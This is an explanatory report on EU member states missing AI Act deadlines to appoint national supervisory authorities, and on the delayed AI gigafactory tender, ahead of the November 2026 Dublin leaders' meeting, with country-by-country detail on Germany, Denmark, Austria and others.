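# EU member states' missed AI deadlines before the Dublin leaders' meeting of November 2026

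## What was reported in November 2026, and who was responsible for what

On 8 November 2026 the news outlet POLITICO reported that sixteen of the European Union's 27 member states had not formally appointed the public authorities that must supervise artificial intelligence under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The act, which applies in stages from 2025, gave governments until August 2025 to make the appointments. POLITICO also reported a second delay to an EU plan for seven AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running advanced AI models. It attributed the delay to governments that were late with their part of the paperwork. On 13 November the leaders of all 27 countries met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to AI.

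### The two findings

On 11 November, the Chinese news site Guancha published a detailed summary of the POLITICO report by Chen Sijia, titled *欧盟首次就AI竞争力开会* (roughly, "EU meets on AI competitiveness for the first time"; 陈, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, had just confirmed that six countries had yet to choose an authority and that ten more had taken only provisional decisions. Those ten governments had picked or announced an authority but had not adopted the national act that appoints it, so sixteen appointments in total were unfinished.

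陈 uses the report to argue that Europe has fallen far behind the United States and China in AI. That framing is not neutral, but the count came from the Commission and does not depend on it. An earlier figure also suggests that many countries were behind. In March 2026, the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list of single points of contact, the one authority in each country that deals with the public, the Commission and other governments. This measure is narrower than the one POLITICO used, so the difference between the two figures does not show how much progress countries made.

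The missing authorities are public bodies, not individual "AI safety officials", and in many cases they are existing regulators that take on new duties. The "data-centre deadline" that moved was the closing date of a tender, in which groups of companies offer to build and run the gigafactories and governments promise to pay a share. No data centre was due to open in November 2026.

According to 陈, the EU body running the tender announced at the end of October that it would extend the deadline because member states needed time to finish their national budget procedures and submit their formal commitments to pay. The summary describes this as the project's second postponement, from November 2026 to February 2027. Sedlák also reported that the deadline had moved again, in *Sliby vs. realita* ("Promises vs. reality") on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, and blamed bureaucracy for delaying a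 Czech gigafactory.

The critics of the delay in POLITICO's report had a stake in the matter. Jan Kavalírek, the Czech government's AI envoy in 2025, who had worked on the Czech bid, said that some documents had clearly not arrived on time and urged governments to keep to the original timetable and conditions. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, concluded from both delays that governments that cannot finish their own work on time should stop accusing the EU of missing its chance in AI.

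### Who does what

The Commission monitors what governments have done under the AI Act and publishes the list of contact points, but in the gigafactory plan it is the promoter. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, presented gigafactories in September 2025 as a centrepiece of Europe's technological independence, and the Commission launched the tender the following summer.

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models across the EU. These are models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026: the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that in November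 the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Neither the powers nor the requests depended on whether Austria, Hungary or any other member state had chosen a national regulator.

Most other supervision under the AI Act falls to the member states. Cabas Arráiz (2026) notes in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* that the Act sets common standards, but effective enforcement depends on national bodies. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on the market, handles complaints and can order a company to correct or withdraw a product. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems, meaning systems for sensitive uses such as sorting job applications, but does not test the systems itself.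 Under the Act, both are called national competent authorities. Someone with a complaint about recruitment software would normally go to a national authority, while questions about the large model underneath it would go to the AI Office.

This split makes broad statements about enforcement harder to interpret. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The Commission was ready to use its new powers over models, but sixteen governments had still not completed their appointments three months later.

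The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) runs the gigafactory tender. A joint undertaking is a legal body through which the EU, participating countries and private partners pool money, in this case for supercomputers and, more recently, AI infrastructure. EuroHPC cannot supply the national share of the money, which has to come from national budgets, so a slow finance ministry in one country can disrupt the whole timetable.

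In the second half of 2026, Ireland held the six-month rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate and adopt laws. This is a separate institution from the European Council. *Europe's AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) describes a presidency programme centred on simpler regulation, including the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends parts of the AI Act. The presidency also made Ireland chair of the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. Uuk reported that at the Board's meeting of 18 November governments compared their experience of market surveillance, among other things, and that the Board endorsed new rules under which an elected chair will serve for two years. The chair can put late appointments on the agenda but cannot make them for another country.

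The European Council is the separate institution in which heads of state or government meet. Its president, António Costa, holds a post that does not rotate. Costa called and chaired the Dublin meeting of 13 November, and the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, hosted it (EconoTimes, *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin*, 2026). In the invitation letter, Costa wrote that he believed this would be the leaders' first discussion of AI's opportunities and its effect on economies and societies.

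The meeting was informal, meaning it took place outside the formal sessions of the European Council, where leaders adopt written conclusions. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) gave 26 and 27 November as the dates of the next formal session. On 12 November, the day before the informal meeting, about 50 leaders from inside and outside the EU met in Dublin and discussed mainly security. They were attending the European Political Community, a forum for political dialogue that European countries set up in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Reports of "the Dublin summit" can refer to either event, but only the meeting of the 27 EU leaders had AI as its planned theme.

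### A legal duty and an optional scheme

Article 70 of the AI Act requires every member state to appoint the authorities, whatever the size of the country or its AI industry. The Act is an EU regulation, so it binds governments directly. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that one week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, some governments had still not formally finalised their designations. Any government without the required authorities after the deadline was in breach of EU law. The Commission can respond with infringement proceedings, which may end before the EU's Court of Justice.

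No comparable rule obliges a country to pay for a gigafactory. The legal basis is Regulation 2026/150, which the EU adopted at the beginning of 2026. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation gave the EU and the states that take part in EuroHPC two options for supporting the investments, one of them a direct contribution. Neither option is mandatory. The European Commission describes the gigafactories as private-led projects that the EU and member states will support. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, put public support at up to €10 billion from EU and national budgets together, with another €20 billion to come from private investors. A government can stay out without breaking any rule. If it backs a bid, it takes on conditions and dates, and the most it can lose by missing them is its place in the project.

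The deadlines differ in the same way. The AI Act sets the date for appointing authorities, so only new EU legislation could change it. The closing date for gigafactory bids, originally 12 November, was set in tender documents, so an announcement at the end of October was enough to postpone it. Strictly speaking, then, sixteen governments missed a deadline under the AI Act, whereas those behind with their gigafactory paperwork got more time before bidding closed.

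The two kinds of delay also affect different people. When a government fails to appoint its market surveillance authority, the gap in supervision is mainly in its own country. A tender has one closing date for everyone, so extending it for late governments also delays selection for consortia that were ready.

POLITICO blamed national governments for both delays. For the appointments this is hard to dispute, since no EU institution can appoint a national authority on a government's behalf. Responsibility for the gigafactory delay is less clear. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributed the stalled plan to a fight between member states over how much the EU budget for 2028 to 2034 should spend on competitiveness, while EuroHPC cited national budget procedures. The two explanations can both be true, and both make governments responsible, but they call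 for different remedies. A government can be pressed to speed up its own procedures, whereas settling a dispute over the EU's long-term budget requires agreement among all 27 member states.

The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for all 27 member states to appoint their authorities | AI Act |
| 30 July 2026 | The Commission opens the tender for at least seven gigafactories | Gigafactories |
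| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models take effect | AI Act |
| Late October 2026 | EuroHPC announces more time for member states | Gigafactories |
| 8 November 2026 | POLITICO reports both delays | Both |
| 12 November 2026 | Original closing date of the tender | Gigafactories |
| 13 November 2026 | EU leaders hold their informal meeting on AI in Dublin | Both |
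| February 2027 | New closing date of the tender, as reported in November | Gigafactories |

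## What the AI Act told governments to appoint, and the first missed deadline in August 2025

Article 70 of the AI Act sets out the duty that sixteen governments had not fully met by November 2026. The European Commission's *Article 70* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, in nine short paragraphs. The first paragraph looks easy to satisfy because a government can give the work to an existing office. The later paragraphs, and several other articles that build on them, require much more.

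### Article 70, step by step

Each country must establish or designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The same body may do both jobs. The preamble passage on the European Commission's *Recital 153* page lets governments appoint any kind of public entity that suits their own administration, so one country can found a new agency while its neighbour gives the work to an existing telecoms regulator.

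The government must then tell the Commission which bodies it has appointed and what each does, and publish contact details for reaching them online. It must also pick one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact. Journalists in 2025 used the Commission's list of those contact points to track which countries had complied, although the list covers only this last step.

Pinto counted four mentions of the contact point in the whole Act and found no definition of its tasks. In Germany it was to be the central link to the AI Office and to other countries' authorities, according to *Single point of contact*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, available on the legal database EUR-Lex, let a national authority use its contact point to ask the AI Office to step in when the authority suspects a breach in an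 AI system the Office supervises. The Office has four months to reply.

Article 70 also requires the authorities to act independently and impartially, protect confidential information and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They need enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Few existing regulators are likely to have had all of this expertise in-house.

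Each government must review these needs every year. By 2 August 2025, and every two years after that, it must also report to the Commission on its authorities' money and staff and assess whether these are adequate. The article sets no minimum budget or headcount, so each government decides for itself what is adequate, although the AI Board can discuss the reports and make recommendations.

### Where the date comes from

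Article 70 of the AI Act obliges governments to appoint authorities but doesn't say by when. Its deadline of 2 August 2025 covers only the contact details and the report on resources. The deadline for the appointments comes from Article 113, the Act's timetable, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces in its amended form. The Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, but point (b) of the timetable brings several parts forward by a year, including Chapter VII, which contains Article 70, and Chapter XII, on penalties. The duty to have authorities was therefore binding from 2 August 2025.

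The day before the deadline, the European Commission likewise wrote in *EU rules on governance start to apply* (2025) that countries had to "designate and empower" their authorities by 2 August.

Giving an authority legal powers is harder than naming one. The AI Act applies directly, but it does not settle which national office may inspect a company, who pays the inspectors or which court hears an appeal. Pinto explains that governments usually settle these matters in an implementing law or another national act. If a government only announces an authority, that authority may lack the legal powers it needs to regulate.

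According to the preamble passage on the European Commission's *Recital 179* page, the authorities and the certification system were meant to be working before most of the Act applied in August 2026. The deadline was therefore set a year earlier, in August 2025.

The amendments of July 2026 kept the 2 August 2025 deadline for appointing authorities but postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI. These now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Recital 40 of the amending law attributes the postponement to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance and to the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities".

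### What each kind of authority can do

The AI Act applies market surveillance to software, borrowing an idea that artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as well established in EU product-safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the provider of a high-risk system must give a market surveillance authority full access to its documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system. The authority can also examine systems remotely and propose joint investigations with other countries or the Commission.

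Source code has stronger protection. An authority can see it only after a reasoned request, and only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements and has either exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's own material or found them insufficient. If an authority suspects, once the high-risk rules apply, that a recruitment tool marks down older applicants, it would begin with the documentation and test data and might never need to see the code.

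Article 74 also narrows the choice Article 70 seems to offer. If AI forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the inspectorate for that product is responsible by default. Financial supervisors are the default for high-risk AI that banks and other regulated institutions use in their financial services. A government may depart from either default if it ensures coordination. For high-risk AI in policing, border control, the courts and elections, it must choose its data protection authority or a body that meets equivalent conditions. These rules make it hard for even a small country to manage with one regulator and give several ministries a reason to want a say in the appointments.

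A notifying authority approves the independent testing organisations, called "notified bodies", that certify some high-risk AI systems. These systems, chiefly AI in regulated products and certain biometric systems, need a certificate before they go on sale.

Most of the rules for notifying authorities on the European Commission's *Article 28* page guard against conflicts of interest. The officials who assess a testing organisation may not also decide whether to approve it, and the authority may not sell certification or consultancy. The authority may leave assessment and monitoring to the country's existing accreditation body. Testing organisations apply in the country where they are established, so those in a country without a notifying authority have nowhere to apply.

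### Two linked duties

Article 99 obliges each country to adopt its own rules on penalties and to notify the Commission of them by the date on which the penalties chapter starts to apply, which was also 2 August 2025. The Act fixes the ceilings, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets out:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
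| Breaking most other duties on companies, such as those of providers and importers | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, and small and medium-sized companies face the lower. National law determines whether courts or regulators impose the fines and to what extent public bodies can be fined. The bans on certain uses of AI had applied since February 2025. In a country without penalty rules, a company that broke one of these bans after August 2025 was acting illegally but did not face a national fine under the Act.

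The other linked duty, in Article 77, fell due first. Governments had until 2 November 2024 to identify the bodies that already protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities, and publish a list of them. The article's original wording, on the European Commission's *Article 77* page, lets these bodies demand the documentation of high-risk systems and, where that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

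Naming fundamental rights supervisors was about the easiest task in the Act for a government, since it needed no new institution. Ireland's list includes the Ombudsman for Children and the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act*. Several governments were still late. Eleven days after the deadline, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Several EU countries missed deadline to set up AI fundamental rights supervisors* that more than half of the countries had notified the Commission, which attributed the delays to internal procedures. Paolucci, in the opinion article *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*, added that some governments that met the deadline may have disclosed only part of their lists.

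By 2 May 2025, 25 countries had named 210 fundamental rights bodies between them, according to the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). Kroet (2025) reported from Commission data that the two exceptions were Italy and Hungary, in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*. The lists ranged from two bodies in Slovakia to 22 in Spain. Italy still had no list on 2 August, nine months after the deadline.

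The amendments of July 2026 also made rights bodies' access to documents under the AI Act depend on the market surveillance authority. These bodies now send their requests to that authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. Where the authority does not exist or lacks powers, rights bodies cannot use this route, although they keep any powers they have under other laws.

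### The approach to the deadline

The Commission had plenty of warning that governments might miss the deadline. Kroet (2025), in *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight*, surveyed all 27 countries and found that in at least half it was still unclear who the regulator would be. An AI Office official was more optimistic and thought that about 95% of governments had chosen a structure and begun the appointments. Both could be right, since a ministry can choose a regulator long before announcing it. The same official expected delays in countries that had just held elections, such as Germany.

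On 25 June 2025 Roberto Viola, head of the European Commission's digital department, wrote to the governments' deputy ambassadors in Brussels. In the letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, he asked for the full list of authorities, their responsibilities and the national act that appointed them. An annex told governments whose act would not be ready to describe the steps taken, the steps still to come, the expected date of adoption and anything in their political situation that might change that date. The letter did not extend the deadline, but it suggests that the Commission already expected some governments to miss it.

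In Pinto's study, which has data up to 23 July 2025, 21 countries had not submitted an implementing law to their parliaments. Thirteen of the 21 were drafting one or had a draft ready, and Pinto found no public trace of a bill in the other eight. Thirteen countries, including France, the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden, had not announced their authorities.

Even that second figure is somewhat generous. Pinto treats the remaining 14 countries as having a known plan, but Bulgaria's came from a minor party in parliament and Germany's from an unofficial draft that predated the 2025 election. Without those two, only 12 countries had a publicly known official plan. Hungary's government had resolved that an "organisation" should take on all the roles, but had not created or named one.

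Pinto gives three explanations for the delays. In France, ministries and regulators reportedly spent months working out who would be responsible for what. Luxembourg's government had sent a bill to parliament well before the deadline, but parliament was still examining it on 2 August. In Germany, the early election slowed the work because outgoing governments tend to limit themselves to routine business. Only the French delay looks like indecision over AI supervision itself. Luxembourg's government could have done little more by August except start earlier.

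A month after the deadline, the Commission listed seven contact points, in Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) reported that the AI Board had also moved its September meeting to 24 October. An official at the Portuguese ministry responsible for AI said the meeting was moved because most countries were behind schedule. The agenda was to include a review of their progress.

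### Why the counts differ

By Pinto's count, only Denmark and Lithuania had completed the legal designation of their authorities by 2 August 2025. This is a stricter measure than the other three counts, of contact points (seven), countries without an announced authority (13) and countries without a bill in parliament (21).

Lithuania was on the Commission's list, but Denmark was not. Four of the other countries on the list were still preparing their laws when Pinto collected the data, Luxembourg's bill was in parliament, and Cyprus had not published a bill. The table compares nine countries on the three measures, using the findings of Pinto and ECO News.

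| Country | Authorities announced, 23 July 2025 | National law around the deadline | On the Commission's list, early September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Yes | Designation complete | Yes |
| Denmark | Yes | Designation complete | No |
| Luxembourg | Yes | Bill in parliament | Yes |
| Ireland | Yes | In preparation | Yes |
| Spain | Yes | In preparation | Yes |
| Cyprus | Yes | No bill published | Yes |
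| Italy | Yes | Bill in parliament | No |
| France | No | In preparation | No |
| Portugal | No | No bill published | No |

The list showed only which governments had given the Commission the name of a body, not whether that body could open an investigation. A country missing from the list could still have taken steps, as Denmark had. Headlines that only seven countries had "appointed a regulator" therefore understated Denmark's progress and overstated that of most of the seven.

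An undated note from the law firm CMS, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, is an outlier in concluding that all member states had complied. The figure of 2,000 probably includes the many product inspectorates that Article 74 makes responsible by default, whereas Pinto counted such bodies only where a national law or draft named them. Those inspectorates do exist, so no country started from zero. But the Commission confirmed more than a year after the deadline that sixteen countries had not finished, which contradicts the note's claim of full compliance.

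### Spain's new agency and Ireland's fifteen regulators

Of the 14 published government plans that Pinto examined, nine had a single notifying authority, while the number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to 13. Most governments relied on existing bodies. Five left out their data protection authorities, against the advice of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which those authorities work together. Germany was one of the five, and its data protection authorities called the decision a "massive weakening of fundamental rights".

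Spain went furthest towards a specialised regulator. It set up the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. AESIA answers to the ministry for digital transformation and was to serve as both a market surveillance authority and the single point of contact for companies and citizens. The Spanish plan also gave the data protection authority a market surveillance role.

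In September 2025 the Irish government announced that it would divide the work among some 15 existing regulators, including the Central Bank, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the Data Protection Commission and the Health and Safety Authority. A new National AI Office was to coordinate them. Kroet reported in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* that the government presented Ireland as one of the few countries fully ready to enforce the rules. But the coordinating office did not yet exist, and Pinto reported that a junior minister in the enterprise department was to act as the contact point in the meantime.

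The Central Bank of Ireland already supervises lenders and knows how they work, so it can examine a credit-scoring system without first learning the industry. Pinto expects existing authorities to benefit from such experience and new ones to lose time setting themselves up. But a new agency can organise itself around the AI Act from the start and gather scarce technical staff in one place. The Irish model needs AI expertise in, or on loan to, 15 organisations, so much of the Irish plan depends on an office that had not yet been set up.

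Neither creating a dedicated agency nor using an existing one guaranteed that the legal basis would be in place promptly. Spain had a dedicated agency two years before the deadline, but its implementing law had not reached parliament by late July 2025. Denmark gave the job to its existing Agency for Digital Government and completed the designation on time.

### The letter from 31 organisations

On 23 September 2025, 31 civil society organisations protested in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and to the EU's heads of state and government. The signatories included the digital rights groups AccessNow, AlgorithmWatch and European Digital Rights (EDRi), and the European Disability Forum. They wrote that "almost no Member State" had met its obligations, according to the full text published by epicenter.works. That was accurate on the strictest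 measure, since only two of the 27 member states had made legal designations.

The signatories put much of the blame on the Commission. Companies were pressing the EU to "stop the clock" on the AI Act by postponing parts of it, and the Commission was considering changes to its digital laws. The signatories argued that governments hesitated to pass legislation that the EU might soon delay or rewrite, and that each government's delay then became another argument for postponement. EDRi's *Open Letter* (2025) introduced the appeal by accusing the Commission of cheering governments on as they missed their deadlines.

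The organisations asked the Commission to stand by the AI Act and enforce it on time, without delaying or reopening it. They also asked it to use its oversight powers to press governments to pass their laws and to appoint and properly fund their authorities. The strongest of those powers is an infringement procedure, which the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page mentions as an option against any country that failed to designate authorities in time. The organisations wanted governments to pass implementing laws before the end of 2025 and to give civil society a role in the new structures.

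They warned that without national authorities nobody could enforce the obligations on general-purpose models, but that task belongs to the AI Office, whose powers were not due to start until August 2026. Their charge against the Commission also fits poorly with Viola's letter, which urged governments to be on time, and with the mainly domestic causes that Pinto identified. Uncertainty about the Act's future may well have slowed governments that were already behind, but it cannot explain delays caused by an election in Germany or a bill stuck in Luxembourg's parliament.

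The signatories were right, though, that delay would lead to more delay. The EU did reopen the Act, and when it postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, it cited the missing national authorities as one reason.

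## How sixteen countries were still without formally appointed authorities, August 2025 to November 2026

The Commission said six governments had chosen no authority. 陈's summary of the POLITICO report identifies them as Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia, but does not name the ten with provisional decisions. That leaves eleven of the 27 member states that had formally appointed their authorities.

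### Who the ten were

In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page listed contact points for eight countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. An asterisk beside Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain meant that the national decision was still awaiting final adoption. The page therefore showed three provisional designations, compared with ten in the November figure. The other 19 entries were blank, which could mean either that a government had chosen nobody or that its bill was already in parliament.

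The non-profit Future of Life Institute has a fuller inventory, dated 17 June 2026, on its site artificialintelligenceact.eu. It lists nine countries that had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve that had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six that had nothing. Removing Slovakia (one of the Commission's six) and Germany (whose law took effect in late July) from the group of twelve leaves ten: the Czech Republic, France, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Spain and Sweden.

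The match is probably at least partly a coincidence. Estonia and Greece had chosen no authorities in June, but the Commission did not count them among the six in November, so both must have made at least a provisional choice by then. Denmark is also a candidate, because its government said in August that its appointments were unfinished. That makes thirteen candidates for ten places. If the Commission regarded the other eight countries as finished, three of the thirteen must have completed their appointments by November. Poland may be one, since the lower house of its parliament passed the necessary law on 11 June. Latvia may be another, because the Commission's list already treated its designation as final.

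The sources disagree about several countries:

| Country | Commission's list, April 2026 | artificialintelligenceact.eu, June 2026 | Commission's confirmation, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Blank | Both authorities appointed by decree | No authority chosen |
| Slovakia | Blank | Both authorities named in a draft law | No authority chosen |
| Denmark, Finland, Malta | Blank | Both authorities designated | Not among the six |
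| Slovenia | Listed, decision pending | Both designated by a law in force since November 2025 | Not among the six |
| Latvia | Listed, no asterisk | Authorities only recommended in a ministry report | Not among the six |
| Estonia, Greece | Blank | No authority | Not among the six |

Hungary is the hardest of the sixteen to explain, because it seems to have made all the required appointments. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Government Decree 344/2025 made the Minister for Enterprise Development both market surveillance authority and contact point, and the existing National Accreditation Authority the notifying authority. Perhaps Hungary never notified the Commission properly, the Commission did not accept the notification, or a later decision replaced the decree. The AI Act requires independent authorities, and a minister does not easily meet that requirement, but the Commission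 lists Ireland's contact point, which is also a minister. If the decree was still in force in November, the true figure may have been fifteen.

Slovakia's draft law names a new Office for Digital Integrity as the main regulator, much as the Czech draft names the country's telecoms office. Yet the Commission put the two countries in different categories, "no choice" and "provisional". Either it knew of some difference between the drafts, or its classification depended on what each government had told it.

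### How the number moved

Several organisations counted at different times, and they did not count the same thing. The table gives the test behind each figure.

| Date | Test | Countries that met it | Countries that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Legal designation complete (Pinto) | 2 | 25 |
| Early September 2025 | Contact point on the Commission's list (ECO News) | 7 | 20 |
| March 2026 | Contact point on the Commission's list (Members' Research Service) | 8 | 19 |
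| April 2026 | Contact point on the list with no decision pending (European Commission) | 5 | 22 |
| 17 June 2026 | Both types of authority designated (artificialintelligenceact.eu) | 9 | 18 |
| Early November 2026 | Formal appointment confirmed by the Commission (陈) | 11 | 16 |

The rows for August 2025, June 2026 and November 2026 come closest to using the same measure, a legally complete appointment. They suggest that the number of countries with unfinished appointments fell from 25 to 18 and then to 16. The three sources would classify some countries differently, though, and the fall of two between June and November, half of it due to Germany, is small enough to come from those differences.

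The Commission's list shows less progress, with a net addition of one country, Italy, between September 2025 and April 2026. This is partly because the list was not kept up to date. Finland's entry was still blank in April, although the law appointing its authorities had been in force since 1 January 2026.

Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) covered 21 member states in June and found a national AI law in force in only four: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. About half of the 21 had bills pending, including Ireland, which had already designated its 15 regulators through a statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation that does not need a full act of parliament. Governments with this option can appoint regulators while the larger law is still being drafted.

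The number of countries that had not chosen any authorities fell faster. In July 2025 Pinto found 13 countries that had not announced their authorities. By June 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu listed six in its lowest grade, and in November the Commission also counted six. Only Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia were in both groups. Estonia and Greece were no longer included in November, but Hungary and Slovakia were.

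### Germany: an election, then ten months of legislation

Germany appears to have left the group of sixteen countries without formally appointed authorities just over three months before POLITICO's report. How it appointed them is better documented than for any other late country.

Germany's early election in 2025 had already slowed the work. The new government's digital ministry (BMDS) did not produce its draft law until September 2025, a month after the deadline, which the draft itself cites (BMDS, 2025).

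The city-state of Hamburg objected to the draft on constitutional grounds. Germany's federal states normally carry out federal law themselves, so they are likely to resist a bill that gives a federal regulator power over AI in areas they run. Hamburg wanted a planned federal centre for coordination and expertise to support state authorities in supervising the newly regulated high-risk uses. It also argued that the choice of regulator broke the AI Act's rule on who may supervise AI in law enforcement and other sensitive fields.

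The federal cabinet adopted the bill on 10 February 2026. It sent the text to the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the states, as "especially urgent", with a deadline of 27 March. That label lets the government take a bill to the Bundestag, the elected chamber, before the states have given their opinion. The Bundestag's printed version of the bill repeated the AI Act's deadline, which had passed more than six months earlier. One of the Bundestag's amendments allowed the states to name common contact persons for dealing with the coordination centre and the central complaints office.

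The Bundesrat approved the law in July. According to Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026), an attempt to call the mediation committee, where the two chambers settle their differences, had failed. Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026) reports that Germany issued the law on 22 July and that it took effect on 29 July, four days short of a year after the deadline. The Bundesnetzagentur became the central regulator. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the federal law gazette, makes the financial supervisor, BaFin, responsible for AI directly linked to regulated financial activities.

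Germany's federal structure clearly caused a dispute, but it is harder to say how much the dispute delayed the law. The draft took about five months to go from the ministry to the cabinet and another five to pass both chambers, which is not unusual for a contested German law. If the ministry had published the same draft a year earlier, Germany might have met the deadline even with Hamburg's objections.

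### Denmark: appointed in 2025, unappointed in 2026

In August 2025, Pinto counted Denmark as one of the two countries that had completed their designations. But on 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not decided which authorities would supervise the AI Act's transparency rules, which had begun to apply four days earlier. The ministry for research, education and digitalisation replied in writing that work on appointing the Danish authorities was under way.

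The Danish ministry blamed the delay on the March 2026 election, which caused the previous government's bill on supervision to lapse. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year, which begins in October, leaving little time to pass it before POLITICO published its count on 8 November. Andreas Holbak Espersen of Dansk Industri, the Danish employers' federation, complained that companies could not put off their own compliance until "the coming parliamentary year".

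Both accounts of Denmark are probably right. artificialintelligenceact.eu cites Law No. 467, in force since 2 August 2025, which made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, coordinating market surveillance authority and contact point, and gave supervisory roles to the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration. Most likely, this law covered the parts of the AI Act that already applied in 2025, chiefly the banned practices, and the lapsed bill was meant to extend supervision to the rules starting a year later. If so, Denmark had a properly appointed regulator for only some of the Act. A yes-or-no count cannot show this, and it is unclear how the Commission classified Denmark in November.

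### Austria and the others with no choice made

In 2023, before Austria had a deadline for appointing authorities, a government package indicated that a new AI Service Desk at RTR, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, would eventually become a market surveillance authority. In May 2025 *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, described the desk as a contact point and information hub and listed no announced supervisor for Austria. A year later artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed none. Austria had meanwhile set up three advisory forums on AI policy, for experts, ministries and interested groups.

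The reason Austria never took the last step is not on record, though the case shows that it was not a shortage of candidates. No Austrian official appears to have attributed it to a dispute between ministries, or between RTR and the data protection authority.

Belgium's coalition agreement for 2025 to 2029 points to the Belgian Institute for Postal Services and Telecommunications as the main regulator, but by June 2026 the government had still not appointed it. Belgium divides powers between a federal government, regions and language communities, which may well have complicated the choice, as the division of powers did in Germany. For Belgium this is an inference, because no dispute over the choice is documented.

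Less information was available on Bulgaria and Croatia. Bulgaria's Ministry of Electronic Governance coordinated the national work on the AI Act, and Croatia's digital development office represented the country at an AI Board meeting in September 2024, but neither role amounts to appointment as a regulator.

### Causes on the record and causes by inference

Elections are the best-supported cause of the delays. The Danish ministry blamed one for its lapsed bill, and Pinto documented the effect of another in Germany. There is also evidence of disputes over which bodies to appoint. Hamburg objected in writing, and Pinto described negotiations in France, although the French evidence is second-hand.

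There is weaker evidence for the claim that governments were waiting for the EU to change the AI Act. It comes from the letter signed by 31 organisations and published by epicenter.works. The signatories also complained that the Commission's failure to respond to Hungary's breaches of the ban on biometric surveillance was adding to hesitation in other countries. Both explanations are plausible, but the organisations were arguing for firmer enforcement and were not reporting what ministries had told them.

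Italy's law took effect in October 2025, Slovenia's in November and Finland's on 1 January 2026, all while the future of the Act was in question. This gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty caused the delays elsewhere. The uncertainty may have given other governments a convenient reason to leave the work unfinished, particularly where ministers had little to gain from finishing early, but the published record does not show whether a government was waiting for clarity or was simply slow.

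The structures that some countries chose probably also added to the delay. Poland's bill creates a new body, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI. The Dutch draft of April 2026 divides the work among ten existing authorities, two of which share the coordinating role. Both designs need a lot of drafting and negotiation. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, so it had fewer divisions of responsibility to settle.

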